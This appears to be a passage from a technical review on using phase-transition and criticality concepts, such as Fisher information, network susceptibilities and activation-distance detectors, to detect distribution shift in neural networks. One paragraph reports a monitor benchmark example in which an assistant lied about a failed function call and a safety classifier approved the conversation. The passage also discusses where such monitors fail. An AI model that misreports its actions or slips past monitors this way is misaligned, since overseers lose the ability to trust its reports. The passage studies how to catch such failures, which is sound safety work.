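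In *Machine learning phase transitions*, Arnold, Lörch and colleagues (2023) proved that a version of this method that compares neighboring settings approximates the square root of the Fisher information, F, from below. A change of about 1/√F in the control parameter shifts the distribution of samples by roughly one standard deviation. For an Ising grid of 1,000 × 1,000 spins, starting from zero field, this change in the field is about 0.0009 at T = 3, 0.00005 at T = 2.3 and 0.000005 at T_c, so the magnet is far more sensitive to the field at the critical point. If temperature is the control parameter, F instead follows the heat capacity, which has a much weaker peak.

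The location of the peak also depends on how the researcher spaces the samples. In *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum*, Issa and Scalettar (2026) spaced them evenly in T, ln T or 1/T. For 32 × 32 spins, the estimated transition was up to twice as far from T_c with one spacing as with another. The difference disappears in the limit of an infinitely large magnet, which has no obvious equivalent for a language model.

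A change of scale can even create a peak. In the copying baseline for the word grids, the probability of success is about 1 − e^(−l/n) for a context of l words and a graph of n words. The Fisher information that one success or failure gives about l is

1/(n²(e^(l/n) − 1))

This quantity only falls as l grows. Using ln l as the control parameter multiplies it by l², and the result peaks at l ≈ 1.6n, or about 80 words for a graph with n = 50. The peak does not come from a transition. Comparing graphs of different sizes would show this, because the peak's height is about 0.65 for all of them.

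### Changes in a language model's output

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to generated text in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*. They varied one number and generated thousands of ten-token continuations at each value. They then used the model's probabilities to calculate how well an ideal classifier could distinguish text generated below a candidate boundary value from text generated above it. The score ranges from 0, if the two sets of text are indistinguishable, to 1, if the classifier can always tell them apart.

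One prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42. For a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, the score had a clear peak at 42. The models without such training had no peak, apparently because their answers did not depend on which number was larger. The peak is a sign of competence, because a model that answers correctly should change its answer abruptly at 42.

Another peak came from a more mundane cause, tokenization. When the prompt was just a number, the output of the Pythia models changed sharply between 2020 and 2021. These models represent numbers just below 2021 with one token and numbers from 2021 onward with two. The peak marks a real boundary in how the models receive numbers, not in what the numbers mean.

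Varying the sampling temperature of the smallest Pythia model gave peaks near 0.02 and 0.5. Arnold and colleagues suggest that the peak near 0.5 is a crossover and not a true transition, because they saw a similar change in a simple model that picks words by frequency, with no interaction between the words.

All these measurements use outputs. The only internal quantity the researchers analyzed this way was the distribution of weights during training. One layer's weights changed rapidly after about 80,000 training steps, around the same time as the outputs, but the researchers did not show that one change caused the other.

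Distinguishability detects any rapid change in a distribution, so a peak alone does not show that there is a transition. If the data source supplies the control parameter, distinguishability can help locate a transition in the data. It does not test whether a feature still tracks its target.

### Network susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a counterpart of the physical susceptibility for a trained network. A small change in the data, such as replacing a fraction h of the training text with computer code, plays the role of the field.

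The definition uses a collection of slightly altered networks instead of a single one. A setting w of the weights has probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

Here L is the average loss (the training error), w* is the trained setting, n is the number of data points and β acts as an inverse temperature. The γ term keeps the altered networks close to the trained one. Let φ be some quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss when only one attention head varies. Its network susceptibility is

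χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ⟨φ⟩ is the average over the altered networks, the derivative is taken at h = 0, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance formula means that nobody has to retrain the network on the new mixture. Researchers sample altered networks, calculate both losses for each one, and check whether φ and ΔL vary together.

A network with one weight responds more strongly when its loss is flatter. Suppose the weight is trained to w = 0, the loss is L = kw²/2, and the new data favor larger weights, so that ΔL = −w. The network susceptibility of w is then 1/(nβk + γ), which grows as k shrinks and the loss flattens. A Curie–Weiss magnet likewise responds more strongly when its free energy has a flat bottom. The network susceptibility cannot exceed 1/γ, however, because the γ term limits how far w can move.

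In a magnet the spins fluctuate, whereas here the fluctuations are in the weights, which stay fixed when people use the model. A network susceptibility therefore describes how the trained weights would tend to change if the training data were different, while a probe fails because the same weights are applied to different data. The two could be related, but a large susceptibility does not by itself show that a feature is about to fail.

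Baker and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. The pattern of responses separated the heads that form the induction circuit from heads with other roles. This is good evidence that network susceptibilities can reveal how a model is organized, but the researchers did not look for a transition in the data.

### A network trained on percolation

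In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) measured network susceptibilities on data from a system that does have a transition. Each site of a 16 × 16 grid is occupied with probability h, and the grid percolates if a connected cluster of occupied sites connects the bottom to the top. On an infinite grid, an infinite cluster first appears at h ≈ 0.593.

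Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict the grid one site at a time. The training examples had values of h from 0.35 to 0.6, and the network received h as an input. Its overall susceptibility was at first negative for h below about 0.475 and positive above, then shrank toward zero as training continued. They interpret this as the network first fitting the middle of the range and then becoming accurate throughout.

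A more informative measure included the loss only at sites that had to be occupied for the grid to percolate, given the sites the network had already processed. This measure was larger at smaller h, which suggested that grids with smaller h were better for teaching the network about percolation. When the researchers retrained the network with more of these grids, it learned more quickly to produce grids that percolate.

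They saw nothing special near 0.593, but they had not designed the experiment to look for critical behavior, and they suspect that the grid was too small. The known exponent for two-dimensional percolation supports this suspicion. On a grid of side L, the transition is spread over a range of h proportional to L^(−3/4). If we ignore constants, this range is about 0.125 for L = 16, which is half of the training range. Making it ten times narrower would require a side of about 345, and the network would have to read about 119,000 sites instead of 256.

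Two other choices would have made a signal hard to see even on a larger grid. The training range ended at 0.6, barely past the threshold, so it covered almost none of the phase on the other side. The researchers also kept only grids that percolated, so the probability of a spanning cluster, which normally rises from near 0 to near 1 across the transition, was always 1 in these data.

Percolation also exposes a weakness of distinguishability. Without the selection, all N sites are independent, and the Fisher information about h is

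N/(h(1 − h))

This varies smoothly through 0.593. An ideal classifier only needs to count the occupied sites, so learning by confusion would not detect the threshold, even on a very large grid. But an activation that registered whether the grid percolates would change rapidly there, and its Fisher information would peak. Examining a network's activations could therefore reveal a transition that doesn't appear in the complete input's Fisher information. To test this, researchers could train networks on all grids, with h from 0.4 to 0.8, and check whether any activation's Fisher information has a peak near 0.593 that sharpens with grid size.

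### Distance from familiar activations

Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs ignore transitions and compare new activations with those from training. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, d, given by

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where a is the new activation vector, μ is the average training vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula measures each deviation relative to its usual size. If one direction normally varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a deviation of 5 in the first counts as 0.5, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second counts as 5.

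Researchers usually report the probability that a detector scores an unfamiliar input above a familiar one, where random guessing gives 0.5. They also report the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested several detectors on a small Pythia language model and five kinds of text, and *MahaVar* (2026) tested other detectors on six sets of images.

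| Test | Detector | Correct ranking | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (*AP-OOD*) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.68 | 76% |
| Text | Perplexity | 0.78 | 59% |
| Text | Learned weighting of tokens | 0.87 | 56% |
| Images (*MahaVar*) | Mahalanobis distance | 0.67 | 91% |
| Images | Highest class probability | 0.79 | 80% |
| Images | Modified Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 70% |

If 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, only about one in 80 alarms from the first detector would be correct. Its results also varied widely around the average. It ranked Twitter posts correctly 98% of the time but posts from the forum 4chan only 35% of the time, so it usually judged the 4chan posts to be *more* familiar than the training text. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), the same distance did better than the other detectors on some changes to recordings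 of brain activity, but worse than chance after a filter removed low frequencies. A single score for "distribution shift" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the kind of shift.

These detectors can still help catch another system's failures. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained safety classifiers on data that excluded seven kinds of misbehavior, then tested them on those kinds. In one example, every function call in the training data had succeeded. The classifier approved a conversation in which a call failed and the assistant lied about it, but a detector flagged the conversation because the error message was unfamiliar.

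Adding detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the share of misbehavior caught from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than came from using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations in Swahili, to measure how often a monitor flags conversations as unsafe only because they are unfamiliar. Developers can make such cases familiar by adding them to the training data.

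*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise treats distance from training activations as a measure of how familiar an input is, not how confident the model is in its answer. A model may answer an unusual question correctly or a common one wrongly.

### Spectra, correlations and reconstruction errors

The covariance matrix of the activations may also change recognizably. Its eigenvalues give the variance along each independent direction. For pure noise of unit variance, with p activations and n samples, random matrix theory predicts eigenvalues between (1 − √(p/n))² and (1 + √(p/n))². With 1,000 activations and 4,000 samples, this range is 0.25 to 2.25. An eigenvalue of 5 would indicate that many activations vary together.

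*EigenTrack* (2025) uses this theory to track the hidden activations of language models, and *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that unfamiliar inputs add a few strong shared directions to the noise. Similarly, in a magnet with a million spins, the largest eigenvalue of the spin covariance matrix, Σ G(r), rises from about 12 at T = 3 to about 190,000 at T_c.

But the million coins that share a hidden probability of heads would have an eigenvalue of about 53,000, so one large eigenvalue does not show that the data source is critical.

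The gaps between eigenvalues might be more useful. Greenspan and colleagues regard directions of low variance as partial evidence that a network treats many details as irrelevant. If a gap closed as the data changed, a summary based on the directions of largest variance might be losing its scale separation. That would resemble the failure at a critical point more closely than unfamiliarity does, but nobody seems to have tested whether a gap closes before a feature fails.

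The range of correlations between tokens is the most direct counterpart of a correlation length. In *Generative Criticality in Large Language Model Temperature Scaling*, Guo (2026) treated the vectors that represent generated tokens as spins on a chain, calculated a susceptibility from their correlations, and found that it peaked sharply at a particular sampling temperature. Sampling temperature changes how the model writes, so this result does not show what happens when the text given to the model changes. A test under distribution shift would have to compare the correlations with those in ordinary text, which are already long-range.

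Other measures track changes in how many activations or features the network uses. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the activations in a language model's last layer become concentrated in fewer dimensions as inputs become less familiar, so this measure again concerns familiarity. The paper suggests that this happens because training builds up broad patterns of activation only for inputs that resemble the training data.

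Another possible signal is a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, which rises when an activation contains something that the autoencoder's dictionary cannot express. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses an autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features to decide whether an input comes from the training distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that small shifts in prompts can lower a language model's performance on standard tests, and that sparse autoencoders can detect these shifts.

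That makes these signals more relevant to reliability, but they do not show which feature stopped working. A low reconstruction error does not show that the features still work, either. A husky in snow might be easy to reconstruct from the "husky" and "snow" entries, even though snow no longer indicates a wolf. An individual entry can also fail on a translation whether or not the rest of the dictionary reconstructs that translation well, as with the "living room" feature that did not respond to French.

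### Signals during training

Some of the strongest claims about criticality in networks concern training. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Wang looked for a transition in the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight changes.

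The method links the weights in an artificial network. Any gradient above a threshold passes part of its value to its neighbors, which may then exceed the threshold too, as in the earthquake model. Wang measured how the largest of these avalanches grows with the number of weights, N, and fitted a power law N^D. The exponent D was 0.90 before the sudden improvement and 1.20 after it, compared with 0.99 for random, independent gradients. With these exponents, increasing the number of weights from 81 to 2,001, the range tested, would make the largest avalanche grow about 18-fold before the improvement and about 47-fold after it.

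Testing eight network sizes is a strength, since many claims of a phase transition rely on a single size. But the main task had only four possible inputs, and the network trained on all of them, which left no new examples to test for delayed generalization. Wang cites a companion study that found the same change in a standard grokking task.

Abrupt changes can also appear in a model's output as it trains. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) trained a small model on Shakespeare and saw its output shift suddenly from fragments to real words, with no matching jump in the loss. *Emergent Misalignment* further trained a larger model on flawed medical and mathematical data, tested it at every checkpoint, and found that hallucinations were an early sign of trouble.

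Developers could use these signals to detect when a feature or behavior forms. The signals do not directly warn of a distribution shift after training, because gradients are no longer changing the weights. A network could pass through a sharp transition while learning a feature that later works everywhere, or learn the snow detector gradually and still fail on huskies.

A trained network can be near a critical point of its own. In *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, Vock and Meisel (2025) examined how signals grow or shrink from layer to layer in 80 image classifiers. A small signal multiplied by 1.05 at each of 100 layers grows about 130-fold, while one multiplied by 0.95 shrinks to less than 1% of its original size. The boundary between growth and decay is a critical point, and classifiers closer to it tended to be more accurate. Being close to this point may affect how sensitive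 a network is to small changes in its input, but it is little evidence of whether the data are near a transition.

### When every activation looks ordinary

Detectors that compare activations can only use distinctions that the network makes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes only 54% of the time. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped.

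A better distance formula would not completely solve this. Li and colleagues also trained detectors on the activations of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not be trained on the unfamiliar images in advance. These detectors still could not fully separate the two kinds of image on difficult image sets. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

A dog is a new kind of object, and someone could notice it by examining the image itself. A shift is harder to notice if the network's activations depend only on whether there is snow. Suppose half the photographs are still snowy after a shift, but snow is now equally common for wolves and huskies. The distribution of activations stays exactly the same, but the snow detector's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

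No statistic of those activations, such as a distance, spectrum, correlation or reconstruction error, can reveal this failure. The outputs have not changed either. The label-free error bound does not help, because it assumes the error is a weighted sum of the model's features, and none of these features distinguishes a wolf from a husky.

A network susceptibility uses the loss, which depends on the correct answers. For a language model, the correct answer is the next word of the text, so researchers can calculate the loss on new text without labeling it. But the next word does not usually reveal whether a statement is true or a request is dangerous, which is what many probes are meant to detect.

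Checking such a feature therefore requires some labeled examples from the new data. Ten photographs would probably be enough to expose the snow detector, since a guesser would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. Detecting a smaller failure takes more labels, about 150 to distinguish an accuracy of 90% from the original 95%.
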